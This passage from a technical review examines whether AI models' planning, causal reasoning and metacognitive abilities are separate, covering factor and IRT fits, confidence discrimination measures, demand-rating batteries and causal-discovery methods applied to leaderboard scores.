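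With n = 9, the number of models, the two-ability version's BIC is 52 points better than the one-ability version's. With the same fit, it would be 63 points worse at n = 10 and about 1,145 points worse at n = 27, the number of test-takers. Counting models rather than test-takers is defensible because three runs of the same model are not independent, but a result that reverses between 9 and 10 is weak evidence. The fitting procedure also pulls each question's difficulty towards the average for its subtask, so the two-ability version's 2,178 parameters are not all free to vary, and BIC is only a rough guide.

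The held-out answers are better evidence. A fit with one ability gives the actual result a typical probability of 70%, and a fit with two abilities that multiply gives it 72%. Fits with three and four abilities do slightly better still, so this measure favours more than one ability but doesn't single out two. It also doesn't show that the structure would hold for a new AI model, since every test-taker's other answers were used in the fit.

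A second term can improve the fit even if AI models do not differ in a second ability. If they all had a second ability of 0, the second probability on a question with a second difficulty of 2 would be 12% for every AI model, so none could have more than a 12% chance of success on that question. The statistical model would then have one ability and a separate ceiling for each question. Some questions may well have such ceilings, for example because the required answer format is awkward, and part of the gain in fit could come from them.

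The second ability may also look flat because its hardest questions are too hard for all these AI models. When asked to name an action that can never become possible, they were right 2.9% of the time on average. The largest Qwen3.5 model, using the agent program, correctly answered 96.5% of the easiest quarter of the second ability's questions and 1% of the hardest quarter. If an AI model's ability is six units below a question's difficulty, its chance of success is about 0.25%, and an improvement of two units raises this to only 1.8%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores limit what they can infer about gains in the second ability. They tested no proprietary systems, and much larger models might not score this low.

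Scores on the other two subtasks that depend mainly on the second ability are above the floor and seem to improve with size. AI models that reasoned step by step averaged about 29% on each, while the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 54% and 57%. In the statistical model, such gains come from the first ability, which these subtasks also require. Larger AI models may therefore be better at questions about what can or must happen, even if structural enumeration does not improve with size.

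The answer format also matters a lot. With step-by-step reasoning, AI models that could almost never name an impossible action on their own could pick one out from four options 69% of the time. Part of the second ability may therefore be skill at searching for candidate answers, which is useful well beyond planning.

Huang and colleagues tested this directly by giving AI models the results of a search. When asked to name a fact that can never become true, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 55% without help and 70% with a complete list of the facts that can become true. A partial list reduced its score to 37%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because its code described the puzzle wrongly. In the statistical model, the complete list raised the second ability but had no clear effect on the first.

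This shows that search is the main obstacle in that subtask, but it is weaker evidence for two separate abilities. The complete list nearly provides the answer, since the AI model only has to name something that isn't on it. Similar help made little difference to the other two subtasks, where scores went from 54% to 52% and from 7% to 10%.

Even if planning does divide into two abilities, we can't tell from this study whether either is distinct from general ability, because it used only planning tests. The first ability rises with model size, as the general factor does on broader benchmarks, and could be that same factor.

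A battery that mixes planning with other tasks could show whether planning is a separate ability, if the planning test is at the right level of difficulty. Cui, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested four AI models on 16 mental operations, including breaking a planning problem into subgoals. Every model scored zero for accuracy on that task. A score that doesn't vary between models can't correlate with anything, so these results can't show whether planning is separate. Cui and colleagues describe the capabilities they tested as "orthogonal", but they base this on a theory of human cognition rather than on the scores.

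### Several kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates the third with an example about aspirin and a headache, which can also illustrate the other two.

An association question is about how likely y is when we observe x, written P(y | x). People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, since that is usually why they took it. An intervention question is about how likely y would be if we made x happen, written P(y | do(x)). Giving everyone aspirin would leave fewer people with headaches, even though taking aspirin is associated with having one. A counterfactual question is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether the headache of someone who took nothing would have gone away with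 aspirin.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the levels as progressively more advanced. If each level builds on the one below, they are not three separate abilities, since an AI model could hardly master counterfactuals without understanding association. But first-level questions are not always easy. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes first-level traps such as regression to the mean, where an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nobody intervenes.

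Causal benchmarks also differ in ways other than level. CLadder supplies the causal graph and all the numbers, so the AI model only has to calculate the answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) supplies only a statistical relationship and tests whether the AI model recognises that this isn't enough to draw a causal conclusion. An AI model could do every CLadder calculation correctly and still advise a company to copy its rivals' habits because of a correlation.

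The paper found that AI models can show this caution but often don't when a user asks for practical advice. Causal caution is therefore partly a disposition, like the refusals in Ai2's safety benchmarks. An AI model may score low because it is trying to be helpful, and may still reason correctly if asked about the evidence itself.

Some causal questions can be answered from memory. An AI model can answer that smoking causes cancer because its training data contains that claim thousands of times. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with new questions that were less likely to be in the training data, and AI models of the time did much worse on them than on older causal benchmarks. The older benchmarks therefore probably measured knowledge to a considerable extent, which would make them correlate with knowledge tests.

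*CLEAR-3K* (2025) argues that model size affects causal reasoning differently from other kinds of reasoning. In its benchmark, models read two statements and judge whether the second explains the first. None of the 21 AI models tested, from five families, reached 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though larger models are better at other reasoning tasks. Smaller models rejected too many explanations and larger ones accepted too many.

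However, a low maximum score doesn't show that an ability is separate. Scores could rise from 0.1 to 0.5 with model size and correlate strongly with every other reasoning test while staying below 0.55. The shift from rejecting to accepting is also a change in how readily an AI model says yes, which can happen while its ability to tell good explanations from bad ones stays the same.

Researchers could test whether causal reasoning is a single ability by giving the same AI models several causal benchmarks and several others, then checking whether the causal ones correlate more strongly with one another than with the others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai et al., 2026) made this kind of comparison for broader capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, using 56 benchmarks and 53 AI models. Benchmarks of different capabilities often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks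 of the same capability did, and some agreed better with benchmarks of another capability than with those of their own. The word "causal" in the titles of two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same ability.

Kearns's factor analysis includes 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In one of them, causal judgement, the AI model reads a short story and predicts whether a typical person would say that one event caused another. In the five-factor analysis, this subtask loads strongly on the same factor as detecting sarcasm and finding a one-letter change that makes a name funny. Logical deduction and recognising formal fallacies load only moderately on that factor.

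The grouping makes sense because the subtask involves predicting people's verdicts about causes. These verdicts depend on who broke a rule and who meant harm, so predicting them takes social intuition more than calculation. A benchmark like CLadder, which requires calculation, might well group with logic instead.

Causal judgement also isn't separate from general performance in these data. In the prediction test described earlier, the average squared error for causal judgement was 0.687 using model size alone and 0.338 using the abilities that Kearns estimated from the other subtasks, such as counting objects and parsing dates.

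The number and range of AI models tested also matter. Cui and colleagues tested four AI models, two of them with reasoning switched both on and off, which gave six configurations. In English, causal reasoning and logical deduction scores correlate at 0.74 across all six, but at only 0.28 without the smallest model, Llama3-8B. The higher figure mostly reflects that one small model being worse at both, and neither figure is a useful estimate of how closely the two abilities are related.

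### Knowing which answers are wrong

Researchers mostly measure metacognition by asking how confident an AI model is in its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways confidence can be accurate. Calibration means that confidence matches the success rate, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, means that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

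A well-calibrated AI model may not discriminate between its right and wrong answers at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A second model is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, but its confidence identifies every mistake.

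Suppose two AI models each answer 1,000 questions, and a person has time to check 200 answers from each. The first model makes 100 mistakes, and the checker can only choose answers at random, so they will find about 20 of them. The second model makes 200 mistakes, but these are its 200 least confident answers, so the checker can find them all. Although the second model is less accurate and worse calibrated, fewer mistakes remain once the checker has corrected the ones they found.

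The AUC described earlier is a common measure of discrimination, applied here to an AI model's confidence in its right and wrong answers. The AUC is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

Discrimination partly depends on how well the AI model performs the task. A model that understands nothing about a question has no evidence on which to base its confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that we can't call discrimination good or poor without accounting for performance on the task. Psychologists account for it with a measure called meta-d′.

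It builds on d′ (d-prime), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. Suppose an AI model judges whether statements are true. It accepts 84% of the true ones (hits) and 16% of the false ones (false alarms). Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. An ideal judge would base its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers, and so a given d′ would produce a predictable pattern of confidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ that this ideal judge would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the AI model actually gave. If meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.6, which means that the AI model's confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers.

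This calculation needs a choice between two options. Cacioli explains that open-ended questions don't provide one, so d′ is not defined for them, and forcing the data into the formula gives a ratio near 1 regardless of the AI model's metacognition. Cacioli instead measures the fraction by which knowing the AI model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right.

The way researchers ask for confidence can also affect the result. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applied meta-d′ to several rating scales and found that the choice of scale makes a substantial difference. Cacioli notes its finding that, on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 78% of the answers in one set of tests fell on just three round numbers.

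### Does discrimination follow accuracy?

If discrimination were just another effect of general ability, the confidence of more accurate AI models would better separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Cacioli tested four small AI models on 5,000 trivia questions and measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to its own words. The last column shows what fraction of the uncertainty about correctness this confidence removed.

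| AI model | Accuracy | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base model | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned to follow instructions | 58% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 15% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80, which suggests that the more accurate models are worse at detecting their own errors. With only four models, though, a rank correlation at least this far from zero occurs by chance one time in three. On a second set of questions, the correlation was exactly zero.

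Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship of −1.00. Cacioli withdrew this result after finding that the automatic scorer had marked correct answers as wrong when they were inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one AI model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Such mistakes easily distort discrimination, since a confident right answer marked wrong looks like a failure of metacognition.

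*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) also found that discrimination did not rise steadily with capability. It was 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for the much smaller GPT-5-nano, but GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.87 and the more accurate GPT-4.1-mini only 0.79. Each AI model answered 108 questions, so a few mistakes could change these figures considerably. One AI model made no mistakes, so it had no wrong answers to distinguish from right ones. Tests of discrimination therefore have to get harder as AI models improve, so that the models still make some mistakes.

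*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) covers a larger sample of 33 AI models, tested on 1,500 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 95%, and discrimination from 0.50 to 0.81. Gemma 3 1B was lowest on both, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest discrimination and tied for the highest accuracy. But the two measures did not always improve together. Discrimination rose from 0.71 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 in Opus 4.5 and then levelled off, while accuracy kept improving in later versions.

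Discrimination can also improve without better self-knowledge. It rose from 0.57 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 in Gemma 4 31B. The older model gave 321 wrong answers with at least 70% confidence, and the newer one answered 83% of those questions correctly. Its confidence was barely lower on the ones it still got wrong, so most of the gain came from making fewer confident mistakes rather than from recognising them.

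By contrast, Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but its confidence in the ones it repeated was an average of 7.9 points lower. This looks like a real gain in self-monitoring. A correlation between accuracy and discrimination across AI models would mix the two kinds of improvement.

There is some evidence that a model's accuracy can change without the information in its confidence changing. When Cacioli raised the temperature, a setting that makes an AI model's choice of words more random, accuracy fell in the four small models, but the information in their confidence stayed nearly the same in three of them. This single manipulation doesn't meet Sternberg's standard for separate modifiability, which also requires a change that affects confidence but not accuracy.

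### Is metacognition one ability?

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 AI models choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Each model's score is the percentage of its wrong answers that it withdrew minus the percentage of its right answers that it withdrew. Among the 12 models whose ranks the paper lists, the rank correlation between accuracy and this score is only −0.19, although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted.

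A rank correlation that close to zero means the two rankings are nearly unrelated, not inverted. Cacioli has since reported a scoring error in the analysis of this battery, so its figures are provisional.

The battery also tests whether an AI model acts on its uncertainty before answering. The model can answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Across the 20 AI models, the rate of answering directly had a correlation of 0.17 with the score for withdrawing wrong answers. Cacioli suggests that monitoring one's answers and regulating one's approach may be distinct, but notes that the true correlation could be between −0.29 and 0.57.

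Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score for withdrawing wrong answers but answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation, but answering directly isn't a clear sign of poor regulation. Under these rules, an AI model that is right nine times in ten should nearly always answer directly, because taking a hint improves its expected score only on the few questions where its chance of being right is below 50%.

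Comparing the battery with the atlas is more informative. The same 20 AI models appear in both, and the rank correlation between their discrimination on the two tests is 0.00. Three Gemma 3 models withdrew their answers sensibly in the battery, but their stated confidence on MMLU was nearly useless. With only 20 models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.44, so the two tests may still have something in common, but their results agree far less than results from two tests of a single ability should.

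Discrimination on one random half of the atlas's questions correlates at 0.87 with discrimination on the other half, so noise in the atlas is not the explanation. The two tests use different questions and ask for confidence in different ways, and either difference could be responsible. Until researchers vary these one at a time, a metacognition score describes an AI model's performance on a particular test more than it describes a general ability.

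Results also vary with the subject. In the atlas, confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones on applied and professional questions (0.75 on average) and did so worst on formal reasoning and natural science (both 0.66). When Cui and colleagues asked Qwen3-Plus in its reasoning mode to reconsider its answers in English, its causal reasoning score fell from 86% to 56%, while its mathematics score did not change.

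### Rating what each question demands

The analyses so far infer abilities from patterns in AI models' scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start with the questions instead. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating questions on one kind of demand, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, five branches of knowledge, and two features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. The rubrics cover metacognition, but none is specific to planning or causal reasoning.

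An AI model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gave almost 290,000 ratings. The rated questions form a battery called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). A question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning, while a logic puzzle might have the opposite profile.

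One of the two extra features is volume. An AI model that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although ten additions require no more mathematical skill than one. Rating volume separately prevents the lower success rate from looking like a weakness in mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues estimate an ability by plotting an AI model's success rate against the level of demand. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A model's profile of abilities does not change when other models are added to or removed from the sample, which avoids a weakness of factor analysis. The profile also suggests why a model fails. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the likely problem is the second ability, because it is the only one below the level demanded.

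Zhou and colleagues found moderate correlations between the demand ratings, which they take as a sign that the capabilities may be distinct. But these correlations are across questions, not AI models, and they depend on which questions are in the battery. If 100 questions require only French and 100 require only arithmetic, the two demands correlate at −1. Adding 200 questions that require both and 200 that require neither changes the correlation to +0.33 without any change in the AI models.

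The ratings can show whether a battery can tell two abilities apart. Prunty and colleagues merged some abilities because their battery had difficulty doing this. ADeLe can separate its dimensions because it contains questions that differ on every pair of them. Testing whether AI models' abilities vary independently also requires comparing the models' profiles.

Those profiles may exaggerate how closely abilities are related. An AI model with good metacognition but poor logic will fail a question that demands a lot of both, and the failure can lower its estimated metacognition as well as its estimated logic.

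ADeLe's demand ratings were better than rival methods at predicting which questions an AI model would answer correctly, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. But this doesn't settle whether its 18 abilities are separate either, because the ratings could predict well just by capturing how hard each question is overall.

Comparing the profiles of 15 AI models gives more direct evidence. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds. This suggests that developers can improve reasoning without increasing knowledge as much, although the models also differed in other ways.

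## Can causal discovery show which abilities depend on which?

AI models trained to reason at length are better at both logic and mathematics, but the training may have improved each directly, so this doesn't show that better logic caused better mathematics. Researchers use causal discovery to try to answer such questions from existing data, without training new models. The result is a causal graph, in which an arrow from logic to mathematics means that if a developer changed only a model's logic, its mathematics would change too.

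### What an arrow claims

Each ability in a causal graph has an equation. If mathematics (M) depends on logic (L) with a strength of 0.5, the equation is

M = 0.5·L + noise

where the noise covers everything else that affects mathematics. A regression can predict either ability from the other, but a causal equation works only in the direction of its arrow. Raising an AI model's logic by 10 points raises its mathematics by 5, while drilling the model in mathematics leaves its logic as it was.

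The arrows in a causal graph therefore help show whether two abilities are separate. If logic affects mathematics, a change in an AI model's logic will also change its mathematics, so the pair fails Sternberg's test of separate modifiability. If no chain of arrows leads from either ability to the other, the pair passes, even if a common cause such as model size makes them strongly correlated.

Causal graphs of this kind can't contain loops, so if two abilities help each other develop, as in the theory of mutualism, the graph can't show it.

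### Looking for arrows in correlations

Suppose that reading affects instruction following with a strength of 0.7, that instruction following affects mathematics with a strength of 0.6, and that reading has no other effect on mathematics. If all three have a variance of 1, the correlation between reading and mathematics is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The numerator of their partial correlation, holding instruction following constant, is 0.42 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, so the partial correlation is also 0. An AI model's reading ability therefore helps predict its mathematical ability in general, but not among models that are equally good at following instructions.

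The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, looks for zeros like this one. It starts by joining every pair of variables with a line, then removes the line between any two that are unrelated or become unrelated when some of the others are held constant. In the example, it removes the line between reading and mathematics, which leaves instruction following in the middle of a chain.

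PC then tries to determine which way the arrows point. If reading and mathematics were unrelated and both affected instruction following, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, their correlation would be 0 across all AI models but −0.74 among models with the same level of instruction following, because a model that was worse at reading would need to be better at mathematics to reach that level. When PC finds this pattern, it points both arrows at the middle variable. The chain doesn't produce the pattern, so PC rules out the graph with both arrows pointing at the middle. It still can't determine which way the chain's arrows point, because more than one graph implies the chain's correlations.

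Partial correlations estimated from real data are never exactly zero, so PC needs a threshold. With 100 AI models and one variable held constant, an estimate has to exceed about 0.20 to count as different from zero at the usual 5% level. If the true partial correlation is 0.1, the estimate will fall short about five times in six, and PC will then delete an arrow that exists.

PC also assumes that no two variables share a cause that is missing from the data. FCI, a later algorithm, drops this assumption and marks the pairs that may have a hidden common cause. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, note that FCI's output also allows for selection, which would be useful for a leaderboard, where developers may submit only their better models. But FCI leaves more arrows undecided. Both algorithms assume that effects don't cancel exactly, an assumption that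 fails in the earlier example of buying arithmetic and planning data.

Other methods give each graph a score, often the BIC described earlier, and search for the graph with the best score. With 1,000 AI models, BIC adds a penalty of 6.9 points for each arrow. Leaving out the arrow from instruction following to mathematics would avoid that penalty but worsen the fit by about 446 points. Adding an unnecessary arrow from reading to mathematics would improve the fit by only about 1 point on average, usually too little to offset the penalty. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, but ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, too many to check. Greedy equivalence search (GES) therefore adds arrows until the score stops improving, then removes arrows until it stops improving again. With ordinary correlations, GES has the same difficulty as PC in determining which way the arrows point.

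### Getting direction from the noise

LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, can find a direction where PC and GES cannot, provided that the relationships are straight lines and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Suppose ability B equals ability A plus noise, and that A and the noise are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best straight-line prediction of B is A itself, and the best prediction of A is half of B. These are the four possible cases:

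| A | Noise | B | Error in predicting B from A | Error in predicting A from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

When we predict B from A, the error is +1 or −1 whatever the value of A. When we predict A from B, the size of the error depends on B: it is 0 if B is +2 or −2, and 1 if B is 0. The errors are independent of the predictor only in the true direction, so LiNGAM draws the arrow from A to B. If A and the noise both followed bell curves, the errors would be independent in both directions, and LiNGAM could not determine which way the arrow goes.

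### Abilities are not in the data

All these methods draw arrows between the columns of a table, and for AI models those columns are benchmark scores, not abilities. In the earlier example, four tests all measure one ability, and none of them affects another. But the first two correlate at 0.72, and still at 0.51 when the other two are held constant, so PC would connect every pair of tests. FCI would allow for a hidden cause, but its graph would still contain only tests. A score is also a noisy measure of an ability, so holding the score constant doesn't fully hold the ability constant.

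Other methods also deal with hidden variables. Some use rank constraints, the simplest of which is Spearman's equality of products. The pattern of correlations shows which tests share a hidden cause, and further patterns can suggest which hidden causes affect others.

Zheng and colleagues describe an analysis of this kind, using nearly 20,000 complete responses to a 50-question personality questionnaire. The questions were meant to measure five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. In the resulting graph, many questions about the same trait were near a common hidden variable, and there were also arrows between hidden variables and between individual questions. But Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the hidden variables as confirmed traits. A hidden variable might match a known trait, mix several groups of questions, reflect a style of answering, or result from the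 method's assumptions.

### How often the arrows are right

Researchers can check causal discovery on simulated systems, because they know the true graph. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 methods on 1,200 such systems. The researchers generated 1,000 by varying technical features such as the shape of the graph, built 100 around everyday processes such as air filtering during a wildfire, and based 100 on scientific formulas.

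The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows it found. A perfect graph scores 1. Each method had 1,000 rows of data and no experimental data. The control puts the variables in a random order and uses regression to draw arrows. GIES is a version of GES that can also use experimental data, and FoundCause is a neural network trained on many causal systems.

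| Method | Generated systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

PC is only slightly better than the control, and LiNGAM is worse on two of the three groups. F1 somewhat overstates the control's performance, because the control draws far too many arrows. On the everyday processes, the control's graphs needed an average of 93 corrections, compared with 34 for PC and 39 for LiNGAM. But those systems have between 25 and 67 arrows each, so a graph with no arrows would need only 25 to 67 corrections.

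In a separate test on systems with 30 variables, LiNGAM's score barely changed between 100 rows and 10,000, so more data does not always help. Its relative performance was best on straight-line relationships, which it assumes. FoundCause's score fell to 0.21 on real datasets with published graphs, although nobody has independently verified those graphs.

Most methods in CausalArena did worse as the number of variables grew, so a graph of three abilities should be easier to find than one with 10 to 100 variables. But CausalArena supplies the variables that the arrows connect, while a study of abilities has to infer them first. CausalArena also doesn't test FCI.

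Experiments can improve causal discovery a lot. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), PC scored 13.6 out of 100 overall from observation alone and 42.7 when it could also use the results of chosen interventions.

### A causal graph of three abilities

Jin and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to find causal links between AI models' abilities. They used the scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks of more than 1,500 models whose base models are known. A base model affects all the abilities of the models built from it, so they treated it as a common cause and removed its influence by analysing each base model's group separately. They treated fine-tuning as an intervention that changes the abilities of the models in each group.

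In the statistical model, each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few abilities, with the same weights for every base model. Each ability is a weighted sum of the abilities that affect it, plus a source of its own, which represents fine-tuning's direct effect on that ability. The causal order of the abilities is the same for every base model, but how strongly one ability affects another can differ.

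Jin and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, uses these differences in strength to find the order. For example, suppose there are only two abilities, reading (R) and mathematics (M), and each equals one score. Reading affects mathematics with a strength of 0.5 among the descendants of base model X and 2 among the descendants of base model Y.

First, the method runs independent component analysis on each base model's descendants. This technique looks for weighted sums of the scores that are independent of one another, not merely uncorrelated, and like LiNGAM it needs data that don't follow a bell curve. It returns a recipe for each source:

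| Base model | One source | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| X | R | M − 0.5R |
| Y | R | M − 2R |

The technique doesn't reveal which source belongs to which ability, so the method has to try different orders. The first ability in an order depends on no other, so its recipe should be the same for every base model, apart from scale. If reading comes first, its recipe is R for both base models, so the order passes. The method then removes the R part from the remaining recipes. The remainder, called the row residual, is M for both base models, so the order passes again. If mathematics comes first, its recipes are M − 0.5R and M − 2R, which don't match, so the order fails.

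No order passes perfectly on real data, so the method averages the nearly matching residuals to get one recipe for each ability, then fits the strengths of the arrows for each base model. Three abilities can be ordered in 6 ways, so four base models allow 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of orders. The method tries them all and keeps the one with the lowest inexactness. Inexactness is the average share of each ability's own source that actually comes from the other abilities' sources, and it is 0 for a perfect graph.

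If the arrow had a strength of 0.5 in both base models in the example, putting mathematics first would have worked just as well. The method therefore needs base models whose arrows differ in strength. Jin and colleagues prove that the method can find the right order in ideal conditions, with at least as many base models as abilities, though it can't fully separate each ability from the ones before it.

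### What the graph contains

The result is a graph with general problem-solving first, instruction following second and advanced mathematics third. These are the strengths of its arrows:

| Base model | General to instructions | Instructions to mathematics | General to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
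| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

The numbers in the first column look large mainly because instruction following varies much more than general ability. Combined with the sizes of the sources, they imply that general ability accounts for 14% to 38% of the variance in instruction following among one base model's descendants. The abilities that come before mathematics in the order account for 62% to 79% of the variance in mathematics, mostly through instruction following. The method estimates an arrow between every pair of abilities, so it finds an order but does not test whether each arrow exists. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive, since two of the abilities could be correlated without either affecting the other.

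The maximum inexactness across the four base models is only 0.04, but this is the lowest value found by searching over both causal orders and sets of base models. Jin and colleagues kept only the five base models whose descendants had similarly structured scores, then dropped Qwen2-7B because the other four fitted best without it. They don't report how low the inexactness would be if they ran the same search on data with no causal order. Hardy and colleagues made a similar check by shuffling questions among benchmarks. Another of Jin and colleagues' measures, which compares the fitted recipes with the original ones, shows errors of 16% to 23%.

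A low inexactness also doesn't guarantee a sensible graph. When Jin and colleagues applied the method to three mathematics subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU, the inexactness was only 0.02, but the graph placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, which they call counterintuitive. On an older version of the leaderboard, the order was truthfulness, general reasoning and then mathematics. The order of the last two agrees with the main graph, but it is hard to see why reasoning would depend on truthfulness.

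### Does the graph survive small changes?

Adding two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, changes the first ability from general problem-solving to a trade-off, with positive weights on general reasoning benchmarks and negative weights on instruction following and mathematics. Jin and colleagues say it is hard to argue which version makes more sense. They suggest that the strengths of the arrows may not differ enough between base models for the method to work reliably. The table above supports this, since the arrows into mathematics have similar strengths in the two Llama models, and also in the two Qwen models.

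Jin and colleagues consider the arrow from instruction following to mathematics stable because its strength is positive for all six base models, ranging from 0.12 to 0.57. It is less stable in another of their checks, which excludes leaderboard models that are worse than the base model they were fine-tuned from. This raises the inexactness from 0.04 to 0.13, and the arrow's strength becomes −0.36 and −0.33 for the two Llama models, 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers say the overall pattern is the same, but an arrow that changes sign between base models is a poor guide to what training on instructions would do.

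The change may be partly because failed fine-tuning damages several abilities at once. Including the damaged models gives the method more variation to analyze, but some of that variation comes from this shared damage rather than from one ability supporting another.

### What the three abilities are

The method doesn't show what each ability is, so Jin and colleagues matched each one to a benchmark. The first ability matches the reasoning benchmark BBH without adjustment. The method allows multiples of earlier abilities to be subtracted from later ones, so they adjusted the second and third this way to make each match one benchmark as closely as possible. After adjustment, the second matches the instruction-following test IFEval, and the third matches MATH Level 5.

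After the adjustment, the third ability is almost exactly the MATH score. The second is a weighted sum in which IFEval has a weight of 0.93 and MATH 0.77. Because the MATH score is part of both, "instruction following" and "mathematics" would correlate somewhat even if IFEval and MATH scores were unrelated.

Jin and colleagues could also have named the third ability differently. Once the first two abilities are taken into account, IFEval matches it as well as MATH does, with an R² of 1.00 for both. If they had chosen IFEval, instruction following would have been at the end of the graph. Choosing MATH still makes sense because the second ability already matched IFEval best.

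The abilities also match benchmarks poorly for some other base models. For the four in the graph, BBH accounts for about 95% of the variance in the first ability, compared with 66% for the descendants of Llama-2-13B. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the figure is slightly negative, which means that guessing the average would predict the ability better than BBH does. Jin and colleagues state that their causal conclusions apply only to those four base models.

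Even if the second ability is instruction following, it may not affect mathematical ability. Jin and colleagues explain the link by noting that mathematics questions require a model to understand the task and give its answer in the right format. In that case, better instruction following could raise the MATH score without improving the model's mathematics, a point they also make in their advice to test designers. In factor-analysis terms, the MATH benchmark would load on instruction following, with no causal arrow between the two abilities.

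A common cause could produce the same arrow. The method assumes that fine-tuning's direct effect on instruction following is independent of its direct effect on mathematics, but a developer who collects better training data may well include both more instructions and more mathematics problems. In a separate estimate that adjusts for pretraining compute, Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning was associated with gains of 13.9 points on IFEval and 3.7 on MATH, and a loss of 4.4 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. They caution that these may not be true effects, partly because people could have chosen particular base models for mathematical work.

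### The fine-tuning check

An arrow from one ability to another implies that changing the first would change the second, so the best test is to change the first and measure the second. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured the effect on all six benchmarks.

Llama-3-8B's IFEval score rose by 38 points. The graph implies that its MATH score should then rise by about 10 points, which is 38 multiplied by IFEval's weight of 0.93 and the arrow's strength of 0.27. This is a low estimate, since any gain on MATH would also feed back into the second ability.

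| Base model | IFEval score | Gain on MATH implied by the graph | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% to 50% | 10 points | 5% to 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% to 50% | 9 points | 23% to 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% to 55% | 10 points | 29% to 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% to 63% | Not in the graph | 13% to 12% |

Jin and colleagues take the results as support for the arrow and note that the effect is larger for Qwen than for Llama, as the graph predicts. The two Qwen models did gain, but by about half and a third of what the graph implies, and Llama-3-8B did not gain at all. Gemma-2-9B improved the most on IFEval, but its MATH score fell slightly. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, so even the 3-point gain might be partly due to chance.
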